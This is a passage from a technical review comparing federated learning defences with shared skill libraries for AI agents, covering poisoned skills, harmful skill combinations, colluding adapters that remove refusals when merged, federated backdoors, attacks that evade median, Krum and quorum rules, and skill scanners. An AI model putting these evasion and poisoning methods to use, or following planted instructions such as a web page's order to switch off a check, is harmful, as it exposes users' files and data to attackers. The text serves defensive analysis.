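A cascading attack works only if the same agent has several of the attacker's skills, which seems much harder to arrange than a single installation. But Zhu and colleagues argue that users and companies often install a developer's whole suite with a single approval, so an attacker could package the skills as, for example, a suite for reviewing prescriptions. Attackers already publish families of related skills, such as the cloned Paperclip skills, although the harm in that case came from one setup guide rather than from a combination.

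The reply shows only that joint installation is feasible. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often agents in open marketplaces have several skills from the same attacker.

A library like SkillClaw's sends accepted skills to every connected agent, so agents automatically receive all the skills in a harmful combination. The attacker still has to get every change past the evolver. If each of three changes had the 61.5% success rate of false records on Trace2Skill, and the chances were independent, all three would get in only about 23% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because changes that look harmless might succeed more often than the openly dangerous ones in that experiment.

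### The number of combinations

A registry could try to test every combination before publishing a skill. For 10,000 skills, the numbers of pairs and triples are:

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000 \qquad \binom{10{,}000}{3} = 166{,}616{,}670{,}000$$

At one test per second, testing the 50 million pairs would take about 19 months, and testing the 167 billion triples would take nearly 5,300 years. Testing only pairs would not be enough, since the average SkillCascade attack used more than three skills. Each new version of a skill would also have to be retested with each of the other 9,999.

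Most of these combinations will never occur on a real agent. An agent with 30 installed skills has only 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Adding another skill creates 30 new pairs and 435 new triples, which is few enough to check at installation. The checker in *When Safe Skills Collide* takes less than a millisecond per installation, but it only looks for ten forbidden combinations of permissions.

Typed data flows would reduce the number further. Each skill would declare what kinds of data it accepts and produces, such as a workbook or a credential, and the system would allow a connection only when one skill's output type matched the next skill's input type. If each of the 30 skills could pass data to just two others, there would be 60 connections to check and at most 120 chains of three skills.

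This works only if skills cannot exchange data in other ways, but they can pass any text through the context window. The history and Slack skills that Gandhi and colleagues studied shared no file or environment variable, and neither called the other. The researchers' scanner found the connection only because a language model suggested it. The scanner's fixed rules found 146 of 267 risky skill sets from SCR-Bench, or 54.7%. Adding connections suggested by a model raised this to 99.2%. An operator who relied on declared connections alone could miss many risky combinations, unless the agent's software also stopped skills from passing undeclared data through the context.

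### Merged adapters

The same problem occurs when people combine parts of AI models. An adapter is a small set of parameters that adjusts a model for a particular task, such as mathematics. Users can download several adapters and add their changes to the original parameters:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2$$

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a pair of adapters, one for writing style and one for mathematics, that make a model unsafe only when both are present. The training procedure rewards the model for refusing harmful requests when either adapter is loaded alone and for complying when both are loaded. To simplify, suppose a model stops refusing when some internal quantity exceeds 10. Two adapters that each add 6 would pass safety tests separately, but loading both would add 12, and the model would stop refusing.

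On one standard test, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers with either adapter alone. With both, it gave harmful answers 91% or 100% of the time, depending on which automated judge assessed them. Merging either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter left the model's refusals largely intact, so a registry that tested each adapter with a few popular ones would probably miss the attack.

*From Purity to Peril* had already shown that several apparently harmless models can merge into one with a backdoor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, removed the need for a trigger. Their merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24% for merges of the unaltered models. But the altered models were not always as safe on their own as the paper suggests. One Llama 3 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to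 23.3% before any merging, an increase that an ordinary safety test should have detected.

These attacks required deliberate training, and merging the unaltered models caused no comparable loss of safety. Ordinary skills can cause harm together without such preparation, as the backup and debugging skills do.

Federated learning has a version of this problem. The most common type of adapter consists of two small matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the change to the model. According to *LoRA Unverified Product Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the security company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, some federated systems check the two matrices separately, so a malicious client can send an *A* and a *B* that both look normal but whose product is harmful. The server could multiply the matrices and test the resulting model, because every client will receive that model. A skill registry has no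 single combination to test, because each agent may have a different set of skills.

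## How pooling skills differs from averaging gradients

Researchers have nevertheless begun to build federated systems for skills. In ordinary federated learning, clients send updates based on gradients, which show how changing each parameter would reduce the model's errors. In the skill systems, clients send edits to skills, so the server has to combine text. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) addresses the same problem for prompts, either by joining the clients' prompts end to end or by summarising them. FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit, both from 2026, use a language model to merge the edits.

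### FederatedSkill

FederatedSkill, from June 2026, maintains a separate skill library for each client. One round goes like this:

1. Each client's agent attempts a task, and an automatic check scores the result.
2. The client's own model reads the trajectory and writes a skill patch. The patch contains new or changed files, a list of files to delete, the score and a one-sentence explanation. The model has instructions to leave out details of the particular task, such as names and figures.
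3. An agent on the server updates a table of which clients can do which kinds of work, with notes on why each client fails.
4. The server agent edits each client's library in turn. It can copy another client's patch, rewrite it to suit the client's model or ignore it, and it logs the source and reason for every change.

Yang and colleagues tested the system with three clients on 20 families of office tasks and compared it with clients that improved their skills on their own. When all three clients used the same model, the average success rate rose from 37.4% to 45.8%. When they used three different models, each client gained 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points. The 44.4% gain in the paper's abstract comes from one model on one family of nine tasks, where it solved eight tasks instead of four.

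Keeping a separate library for each client raised scores by 9.8 to 12.2 points on five of the task families, compared with giving every client the same skill.

The logs record what the clients learned from each other. In one task, the Kimi client had to build a production plan from a figure that combined overdue work with new demand. When it worked alone, it counted the demand twice. With FederatedSkill, it had a formula for separating the overdue work from the new demand, which the Qwen client had written six rounds earlier.

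Unhelpful lessons spread the same way. The GLM client wrote a table of field names for comparing datasets, and the server copied it to Kimi's library but not to Qwen's. The table did not cover data-centre hardware, so Kimi used generic field names on a task about that subject and failed. Qwen took the correct names from the task and succeeded.

*Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for FederatedSkill. On the 23 tasks from which it built its skills, FederatedSkill raised the success rate from 84.1% to 88.4%. But on new tasks from the same benchmark, it reached only 76.1%, compared with 84.7% for agents that shared nothing. The researchers made this comparison while testing their own system, so they had an interest in the outcome, but it still suggests that the gains may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

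Yang and colleagues assumed that all clients were trustworthy and left poisoned patches to future work. The server agent has instructions to apply a patch in full if it has a perfect score, instead of merging pieces of it. Because the server cannot check the score, a malicious client could get a harmful patch applied in full by claiming a perfect score.

Another instruction might limit the damage: when in doubt, the server agent should prefer a client's own patch to another client's successful one. This would help protect clients that can already do a task, but those that need help from others would still be exposed.

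### FedSkillGit and its release vote

FedSkillGit, from October 2026, has all clients improve one shared skill. Its design borrows from Git, the system programmers use to track and combine changes to code. In each round, some clients try tasks with the current version and propose a limited number of edits, each adding or replacing a rule. Software on the client removes private details before sending the edits.

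A merge agent on the server combines the edits into a candidate skill. Every client then scores the candidate on its own held-out tasks and reports the success rate. The server publishes the candidate if

$$s(\text{candidate}) \geq s(\text{current})$$

where *s* is the combined score across all clients. If the candidate fails, the current version stays in use. After two failures in a row, the process ends.

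*FedSkillGit* reports tests with ten clients, three of which proposed edits in each round. The system beat clients working alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.3 percentage points and at most 10.1. It came close to a version that pooled everyone's data, with a median gap of 0.8 points. The tests covered general questions, mathematics and questions about scanned documents. They did not involve actions on a user's files, so they give little evidence of how the system would handle skills that run commands.

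FedSkillGit did not test a malicious client either, and none of the five limitations it lists concerns one. The merge agent has instructions to drop an edit only if it duplicates another or has an invalid structure. Its instructions also include "Do not rewrite client text and do not average edits". If the agent follows these instructions, a harmful edit in the correct format will reach the candidate skill.

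The release vote is then the main safeguard. Like SkillClaw's nightly comparison, it measures only task success. A tie is enough for release, so a harmful rule can pass without raising the score.

A client could also lie about its score. Suppose the server takes a plain average over ten clients, and the current version scores 80%. If one client falsely reports 100% for the candidate, the candidate passes as long as the other nine average at least 77.8%. One false report can therefore hide a drop of about two points, but not much more, because no client can report a score above 100%. The harm that an edit can do has no comparable limit.

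### Five differences

FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit keep the basic arrangement of federated learning, but the contributions differ in five ways that matter for defence:

| Property | Averaged model updates | Pooled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Numbers in a single space, where distances are easy to calculate | Text and code, with no agreed way to measure distance |
| Honest contributions | Many estimates of the same parameters | Specialised knowledge about different tasks |
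| Effect of combining | Dilutes a bad contribution | Often leaves a bad contribution whole |
| Possible damage | A change in parameters, which the server can cap | Any action that the user's permissions allow |
| What users receive | One merged model | Whichever skills their agent retrieves |

A server can calculate the distance between two model updates, or take the median of a hundred. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's update may instead be text or a set of rules, which the server has to merge rather than average. Embeddings provide a distance between texts, but that distance doesn't measure danger. "Save a copy, then delete the rows" and "delete the rows without saving a copy" would probably have similar embeddings, although only the first is safe.

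Dividing a contribution into labelled fields helps with part of the problem. *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system in which agents share knowledge about which tools to use, with usage statistics in one field and warnings against using a tool in another. The server can then limit and combine the numbers while keeping the warnings intact. But a harmful instruction would be in a text field, where numerical defences don't apply.

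**Honest contributions.** All clients in federated learning estimate the same parameters, so a value far from the rest is at least somewhat suspicious. A payroll skill and a skill for reading scanned invoices do different jobs, so a difference between them is not evidence that either is poisoned. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) makes a similar point about teams whose agents hold different evidence, where an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not. Standard robust aggregation rules such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean reduce the influence of outliers, so they could discard the most useful contribution.

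This difference is a matter of degree, because clients in federated learning also have different data, and their honest updates can differ widely. FedSkillGit is closer to federated learning than FederatedSkill is, because all its clients edit one skill for similar tasks. If nine of those clients propose the same rule and one proposes the opposite, the disagreement is informative.

**Effect of combining.** Averaging always shrinks an individual update, whereas a merge agent may copy an edit word for word. A merge agent can also correct mistakes, as Yao and colleagues found when they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash notes from a weaker model's reasoning. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 84.1% to 73.9% when the notes were simply pooled, but rose to 89.9% when a language model first combined them into general lessons.

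The mistakes in that test were accidental and so often contradicted each other, but an attacker's contributions can be consistent. For example, Trace2Skill's merging stage failed to remove the planted behaviour in most of the PoisonedEvolution trials.

**Possible damage.** A server can cap the size of a model update. This limits how far one client can move the model, although a small change in parameters can still alter its behavior. Capping the length of a skill patch does not have the same effect. FedSkillGit limits the number of edits per client, but the attacker who cloned a presentation-making skill needed only three new lines to upload users' files. Those lines acted with whatever access the agent had.

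**What users receive.** A federated server can test the one model that everyone will use, but a skill library has no single combination to test because agents retrieve different skills. This selective retrieval protects some users, since an agent that never opens payroll files will probably never load a poisoned payroll skill.

Harm from a bad skill is also harder to see in an average. If 2% of tasks involve payroll and a bad skill ruins half of them, the overall success rate falls by only one percentage point, which testers could easily mistake for chance.

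### One bad contribution among many

Suppose 100 clients have equal weight in a federated average, and 99 of them return 2 for a parameter. The last client returns 12. The average is then

$$\frac{99 \times 2 + 12}{100} = 2.1$$

The bad value is 10 away from the others but moves the average by only 0.1. With 1,000 clients, it would move the average by 0.01.

Now suppose one of the 300 skills in a library is a poisoned spreadsheet skill. When an agent retrieves it, the skill's whole text normally goes into the model's prompt, as *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) notes. The other 299 skills do not weaken the harmful instruction. Adding 700 skills for unrelated tasks would reduce the poisoned skill's share of the library from 0.33% to 0.1%, but agents working on spreadsheets would load it as often as before.

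Other skills help only if the agent retrieves them instead. The risk therefore depends on how often agents load the bad skill and how often they then follow it:

$$\text{share of tasks harmed} = \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{rate of following}$$

If agents load the spreadsheet skill in 5% of tasks and follow the harmful instruction half the time, they cause harm in 2.5% of all tasks. The user in each of those tasks suffers the full harm. In *EVOMAL*, a single planted skill led one model to write infected skills in about a fifth of its tasks.

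This comparison makes averaging look safer than it is, because it assumes that the bad client sends an update of ordinary size. In the example, the bad client could move the average to 12 by sending 1,002. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no linear combination of updates withstands a Byzantine client.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that this works on real models. They trained an image classifier to label cars with certain features, such as green paint, as birds. Averaging cancelled out most of the backdoor when the attacker sent an ordinary update, but a single update multiplied by 100 made the backdoor work almost every time. The model's accuracy on other images did not suffer.

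The advantage of numerical updates is that the server can measure each one and shrink any that exceed a set limit, which is known as norm clipping. With 100 equally weighted clients, a clipped update can move the average by at most a hundredth of that limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes clipping as a defence against oversized updates, but also considers attackers who stay within the limit. These attackers can still push the model in a harmful direction, but less in each round.

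Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In the image experiments, its success rate gradually declined as honest clients kept updating the model. A poisoned skill does not fade this way, because its text stays the same until someone edits or deletes it.

### Advantages of skills

People can read skills. In one FederatedSkill experiment, the clients and server exchanged about 3.5 MB in total, or roughly 3.5 KB per transfer, which is a page or two of text. *Federated Agent Optimization* gives a figure of about 76 MB per round for a system that shares adapters, and a person cannot tell what an adapter will do by looking at its numbers. Reading a skill does not catch everything, as the AIR test skill showed, but it gives a reviewer a chance to notice an instruction to upload files.

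The same readability creates a privacy risk, since a patch can quote private data directly. Yang and colleagues found that the patches clients sent out contained about 5% of the sensitive details in the trajectories, compared with 52% for an ordinary summary of the same trajectories.

Skills are also easier to attribute than gradients. FederatedSkill used its logs to trace the table of field names to the GLM client, and FedSkillGit records what happened to each proposed edit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that when a federated system hides individual updates from the server, the server cannot detect a malicious update or identify who sent it.

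A reviewer can test one skill without the rest of the library, and a client can measure whether it helps. *Federated Agent Optimization* proposes that clients add shared items one at a time and keep an item only if it raises the success rate on held-out tasks by at least 2*e*, where

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

Here *m* is the number of items, *n* is the number of held-out tasks and *η* is the acceptable chance that the client ends up worse off than with no items. For ten items, 100 tasks and a 5% chance, *e* is about 0.23, so each item would have to raise the success rate by 46 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the requirement falls to 4.6 points. The formula is conservative, but it shows that confirming a small benefit takes many held-out tasks.

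Finally, an operator can delete a bad skill without retraining a model or losing the other skills. Deletion does not remove copies that agents have already made, and attackers can also use it. FederatedSkill's patches can propose deleting files, so a malicious client could try to remove a safety check from the shared skills without adding any harmful text.

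## Robust aggregation and requirements for independent support

Clipping limits how far a bad update can move an average, but the server still counts that update. Robust aggregation rules try to keep bad updates out of the result by relying on what most clients agree on. These rules work only on numbers, but a skill library can use the same idea by requiring several contributors to support a lesson or by letting them vote on a new version.

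### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one parameter. The mean is 2.8, more than twice the value sent by any of the four honest clients.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, here 1.0. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest:

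$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

Here *n* is the number of clients, *β* is the share of values dropped at each end, and $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter *k*. With *β* = 0.2, the server drops 0.9 and 10, and the result is 1.03.

Both rules work only if attackers are a minority. The trimmed mean also requires the operator to set *β* at least as high as the share of attackers, which is usually unknown. The proofs assume that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, and that honest values are not too skewed (for the median) or too prone to extremes (for the trimmed mean).

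Yin and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits with 40 machines, 5% of which trained on reversed labels, so that a 0 was labeled as a 9. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update. The server gives each update $V_i$ a score and picks the lowest:

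$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The sum covers only the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to $V_i$, where *f* is the number of Byzantine clients the rule must withstand. With five clients and *f* = 1, it covers the two closest updates. The updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the update of 10 scores about 160, so Krum returns 1.0.

Krum's score leaves out distant updates because otherwise one attacker could send an extreme update that shifted the centre of the whole group, and a second attacker could send exactly that centre and be selected. Krum's proof requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients. The proof also assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and vary little relative to their size. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

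More clients do not remove the attackers' influence if their share stays the same. Yin and colleagues proved that, even in well-behaved problems, the error of any rule is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

where *α* is the share of attackers and *N* is the number of examples per client. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10% attackers, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000 clients, the second term falls to 0.001, but the attackers' term is still 0.01.

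Disagreement among honest clients makes the problem worse. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measured a rule by its worst case: the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They showed that no rule can bring this ratio below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The limit on the ratio of squared error to honest variance is one third with two Byzantine clients out of ten, and 2 with four. If honest updates spread ten times as widely, the squared error can therefore grow a hundredfold. Contributors to a skill library specialise in different tasks, so they are close to the worst case for these aggregation rules.

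Handling parameters separately can also produce a result that matches no client's update. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median at each position is 0, so the result is (0, 0, 0). Krum avoids this by selecting one client's entire update, but it discards what the other clients learned.

### Attacks that work within the rules

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor attack easier. Late in training, honest updates scatter widely around the current model, so an attacker can get a backdoored model selected by submitting one very close to the current model. In a test with 1,000 participants, Krum selected the backdoored model with high probability even when only a tiny fraction of participants were attackers. Because Krum does no averaging, the attacker does not need to enlarge the update. Median-based aggregation would block that enlargement,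 but it reduced the accuracy of a word-prediction model from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack.

The rules assume that harmful updates look different from honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can hide within the ordinary spread of honest values. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious and send the same value, that value becomes the median when two honest clients send more extreme ones. By the paper's estimate, the attackers can move their value 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean and still expect this to happen.

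The attackers shift every parameter in this way at once. Krum also tends to select such an update, because every honest update is far from the average in at least a few of its many parameters, while the malicious one is only slightly off in each. With 20% of clients corrupted, the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. It could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

A result within the range of honest values can still be wrong. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest client's value but moves the model in the opposite direction from the honest average.

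*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) tailored its attacks to the aggregation rule in use. As *FoggyTrust* (2026) explains, the attacker solves an optimisation problem to push the model, under that rule, as directly as possible against the direction honest updates would move it. The attacks substantially increased error rates on four supposedly robust methods. Two defences adapted from those against data poisoning helped only in some cases.

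### How many attackers are realistic

These attacks often require the attacker to control a large share of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks reduced the accuracy of robustly trained models by less than one percentage point in most settings. Simple clipping protected about as well as more complex rules.

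They also described plain averaging as highly robust, which is harder to accept. When 0.01% of clients sent altered models, accuracy on a handwriting benchmark fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. The study also covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy. In the word-prediction experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the same share of malicious participants, 8 of 80,000, was enough to make a backdoor work half the time under plain averaging.

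The choice of rule can cost more than an attack would. On an image benchmark with 1,000 clients whose data differed, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum uses one client's update per round, which is a poor substitute for the whole group when clients have different data.

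### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests disagree about which rule is best. In *SpectralKrum* (2025), full Krum averaged 26% to 28% accuracy under attack, worse than the median rule. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) left Krum out of its comparison because one wrong selection could bring accuracy close to zero.

Krum did much better in *LiBRA* (2026), which tested backdoors triggered by one or nine altered pixels. The attacks succeeded 86% to nearly 100% of the time against the median and trimmed mean, but only about 10% of the time against Krum and Multi-Krum.

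*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) also favoured Krum. When two of four clients colluded, the median and trimmed mean did no better than an undefended average, while Krum recovered. Krum's proof does not cover even one attacker among four clients, and by its formula, two attackers who sent identical updates would each score zero, so Krum would select one of their updates. Its success here presumably depended on how the attack worked.

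All these rules get worse as attackers approach half of the clients. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation*, the existing methods stayed above 98% accuracy on handwritten digits when 20% to 30% of clients were attackers. Plain averaging did too, so the attack was probably mild. With 45% to 50% attackers, a rule based on the geometric median fell to 70.9%, below plain averaging at 81.2%.

Attackers may not need to coordinate, either. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accepted that centrally directing hundreds of thousands of compromised phones is impractical, so each compromised device in their attack works alone. It pushes in a preset malicious direction and uses the sequence of global models it has received to estimate how far it can safely go. The attack got past eight defences across six datasets. A server with its own trusted dataset could reduce the damage, but collecting one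 conflicts with the purpose of federated learning.

Attacks and defences have also been developed for federated training of language models. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that generates malicious updates with the statistical patterns of honest ones. The attack lowered the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% while evading checks of distance and similarity. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences on the same two text datasets. No aggregation rule has proved reliable against every attack, even for numerical updates.

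### A quorum for new lessons

A library cannot take the median of two instructions, but it can count how many contributors support each one. Chen and colleagues tried this as a defence against their own attack, PoisonedEvolution. Their provenance-diversity gate checks the evidence for a lesson before the evolver's edit becomes part of a shared skill. It requires support from at least three users in three separate clusters of related accounts. It also rejects lessons that draw most of their evidence from one source and penalises records with very similar text.

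The gate blocked all 25 candidates that carried an instruction to send out sensitive data. Without it, all 25 would have entered the skill. But every candidate's malicious records came from a single cluster, which is the pattern the gate is designed to detect. The test did not include an attacker who spread the records over three accounts that looked unrelated. It also assumed that the system knew which records supported the same lesson, which is difficult to determine when an attacker varies the wording and the tasks.

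The evidence that the gate accepts honest lessons is even weaker. It accepted one control, which was based on five varied sessions. A gate that wrongly rejected half of all honest lessons would still accept a single control half the time. The penalty for similar text could be a particular problem because honest agents that run on the same model may describe the same fix in nearly the same words.

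A quorum is hardest on rare but useful lessons. Suppose a library has 100 clients, and each has a 1% chance per round of needing to repair a workbook from an old accounting program. On average, one client per round learns how to do it. The chance that at least three do so in the same round is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.01^i \; 0.99^{100-i} \approx 0.08$$

A lesson about this repair from honest accounts would therefore meet a quorum of three in only about 8% of rounds, while an attacker with three accounts can meet it in every round.

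The library can help honest contributors by keeping evidence from earlier rounds. The following table shows the chance that enough different clients have encountered the procedure:

| Quorum | Within 1 round | Within 5 rounds | Within 10 rounds | Accounts an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% | over 99% | 2 |
| 3 | 8% | 87% | over 99% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 55% | 97% | 5 |

With a daily update, a quorum of three would usually delay this lesson by several days, which may be acceptable. The delay would be about ten times longer for a procedure ten times rarer. Raising the quorum from three to five forces the attacker to control two more accounts, but it also cuts the chance of approving the honest lesson within five rounds from 87% to 55%.

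An operator could reduce this burden by setting the quorum according to risk. One contributor might be enough for a rule about number formats, while a rule that deletes files or installs software would need five. Someone would still have to classify each rule correctly, which can be difficult because a harmful rule can look routine.

### When three accounts are one person

A quorum counts accounts, so one party can meet it with several Sybil accounts. Mouri and colleagues note that running fake federated learning clients on emulated phones is cheap, though the operator may detect them by verifying devices. A skill library is more exposed because a few accounts can be enough. Almost anyone can create three accounts, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues could argue that nobody controls the 250 million phones in a federated learning system.

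The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get more accounts. In a public registry with free sign-up, a quorum of three is a small obstacle. In a company library that ties each contributor to an employee, the attacker would have to recruit or compromise three people. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about federated learning among banks or hospitals, where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

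Limiting how much each account can contribute also helps. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning. The equivalent for skills would be to count each user only once per lesson, however many sessions they supply. This would prevent a single account from supplying all three false records in PoisonedEvolution.

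But verified identities do not guarantee independent evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that false evidence can also enter through an outside source that agents consult. If agents visit a malicious web page and follow its instruction to switch off a check before saving, the resulting records come from real users who have never met. Those users would satisfy any quorum, as would honest agents that have all learned the same harmful shortcut from the same model and test.

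To determine whether support for a skill is independent, the library would have to check whether the supporting sessions share a web page, a model, a skill or a test. It would then count fifty sessions that relied on one page as one piece of evidence. The library could record some of these connections automatically, but it cannot easily determine which of them caused the agents to agree.

### A vote on measured performance

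Contributors can also vote on a candidate skill by measuring how well it works for them. The result is a number, so the server can use a median after all. Suppose nine clients find that a new version lowers their success rate by 4 percentage points, and a tenth falsely reports a gain of 40. The mean change is

$$\frac{9 \times (-4) + 40}{10} = +0.4$$

A server that uses the mean would accept the new version, but one that uses the median would reject it because the median is −4.

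The attacker would need many more accounts to get the new version past the median. With nine honest reports of −4, eight false reports of +40 would leave the median at −4, but a ninth would raise it to +18.

But a rule that ignores false reports from a minority of clients also ignores true reports of harm from a minority. Suppose a new version scores one point higher for eight clients and 30 points lower for the two that process payrolls. The mean change is −5.2, so a rule based on the mean correctly rejects the version, while one based on the median, which is +1, accepts it. The server cannot tell from the reports alone whether the two large losses are false. Letting any client veto a release by reporting a large loss would protect the payroll users, but it would also let one malicious client block every improvement.

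Grouping clients by task would help. The server could take a separate median for each group, such as payroll users, and require each group to do at least as well as before. But an attacker can more easily control a small group. In a group with two honest members, an attacker needs only three accounts for a majority.

Neither the mean nor the median would stop a payload that leaves task scores intact. Suppose a new spreadsheet skill repairs formulas slightly better than the old one but also copies each workbook to an outsider. All ten clients test it and honestly report a gain of two points. The mean and median are both +2, so the skill passes, even though no client checked whether it sent workbooks elsewhere.

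This weakness does not depend on how the server combines the scores. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that ordinary measures of model quality show how well a model has learned its main task, but not what else it has learned. An attacker who wants a skill to spread has an incentive to make it useful.

Clients could also report safety results, such as whether a test run contacted an unknown server or changed files outside its folder. The median of those reports would be robust to a few false ones, but it would still miss a payload that was inactive during the tests or affected only a minority of clients.

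### Comparing answers from separate skills

A library can also apply a majority rule when an agent uses its skills. RobustRAG, a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. A malicious document can then change only one answer. If four documents support the correct answer and a malicious fifth supports another, the majority answer is still correct.

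This approach suits skills when several independent ones cover the same question and their answers are short enough to compare. If an agent consulted five skills for a program's official download address, an imitation address from one would stand out if the other four gave the real one. Isolation also stops one skill's text from changing how the model reads another. But the agent has to compare the answers before it acts, because running all five skills would also run any malicious script in them.

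The five skills must also come from different sources. If an attacker has filled the registry with near-identical copies, three of the five search results may be the attacker's, which would give the false address a majority. For many specialised tasks, the library may contain only one relevant skill, leaving nothing to compare it with.

Procedures with several steps are much harder to combine. Suppose three skills remove faulty rows from a workbook, and all of them are safe:

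- One saves a copy of the workbook, then deletes the rows.
- Another moves the rows to a second sheet, then deletes them from the first.
- The third writes the rows to a log file, then deletes them.

If the agent keeps only the steps that a majority of the skills recommend, it keeps "delete the rows", which all three include. Each way of preserving the data appears in only one skill, so the agent drops all of them. The resulting procedure is unsafe, even though all three skills were safe and no attacker was involved. The coordinate-wise median fails in the same way when it turns three different updates into (0, 0, 0). An evolver that keeps only what many records share could also make this mistake.

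Some tasks also need information from several skills. Brito and Baquero tested teams of agents on questions where the evidence was split between specialists. Removing an essential specialist changed the answer in 10 of 21 cases that the team had answered correctly. A majority vote among specialists answering alone would often fail on such questions, because no single specialist has enough evidence.

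Choosing among complete procedures avoids mixing steps from different skills. The agent could run each skill on a separate copy of the workbook, without network access, and keep the result that most of them produce. This is closer to Krum, which selects one whole update. It works best when a task has one correct result, such as a recalculated total. A skill could still produce the correct workbook and cause harm in some other way, so agreement on the result does not justify running the skill later with full access.

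## Anomaly detection and skill scanners

Requiring agreement limits what a few bad contributors can do to a shared skill, but it doesn't identify the bad contributions. Anomaly detection tries to identify them by looking for contributions that differ from the rest. Skill scanners instead look for signs of harm in the skill itself.

### Odd updates and honest specialists

A federated server can check an update's direction as well as its size. An update that points in an unusual direction may be pulling the model towards a different goal. The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity:

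$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The updates (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as large, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

Two older defences used this measure in opposite ways. FoolsGold (2018) gave less weight to clients whose updates kept pointing the same way, on the assumption that Sybil clients share a goal and so send more similar updates than honest clients do. FLAME (2022) grouped updates by direction and discarded those outside the majority group. It then clipped the remaining updates and added random noise to weaken any backdoor.

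In a skill library, a rule like FLAME's could discard honest specialists, while one like FoolsGold's could penalise honest agents that share a model.

Unusual skill files are not necessarily malicious. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that compares statistics of a skill's text, such as how random its characters look, with those of harmless skills. This makes encoded or encrypted code stand out. The full scanner, which also applies four other tests, flagged 1.75% of 138,133 public skills. When the researchers inspected the skills with the highest scores, most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners.

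### Pattern rules and code analysis

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for dangerous commands, paths to stored passwords or known malware. VirusTotal, for example, passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines. Code analysis traces how data moves through a program. It can reveal a script that reads a password file, encodes the contents and sends them to a server, which harmless code rarely does. Both methods are fast. SkillsMetric, for instance, checks 142 skills per second.

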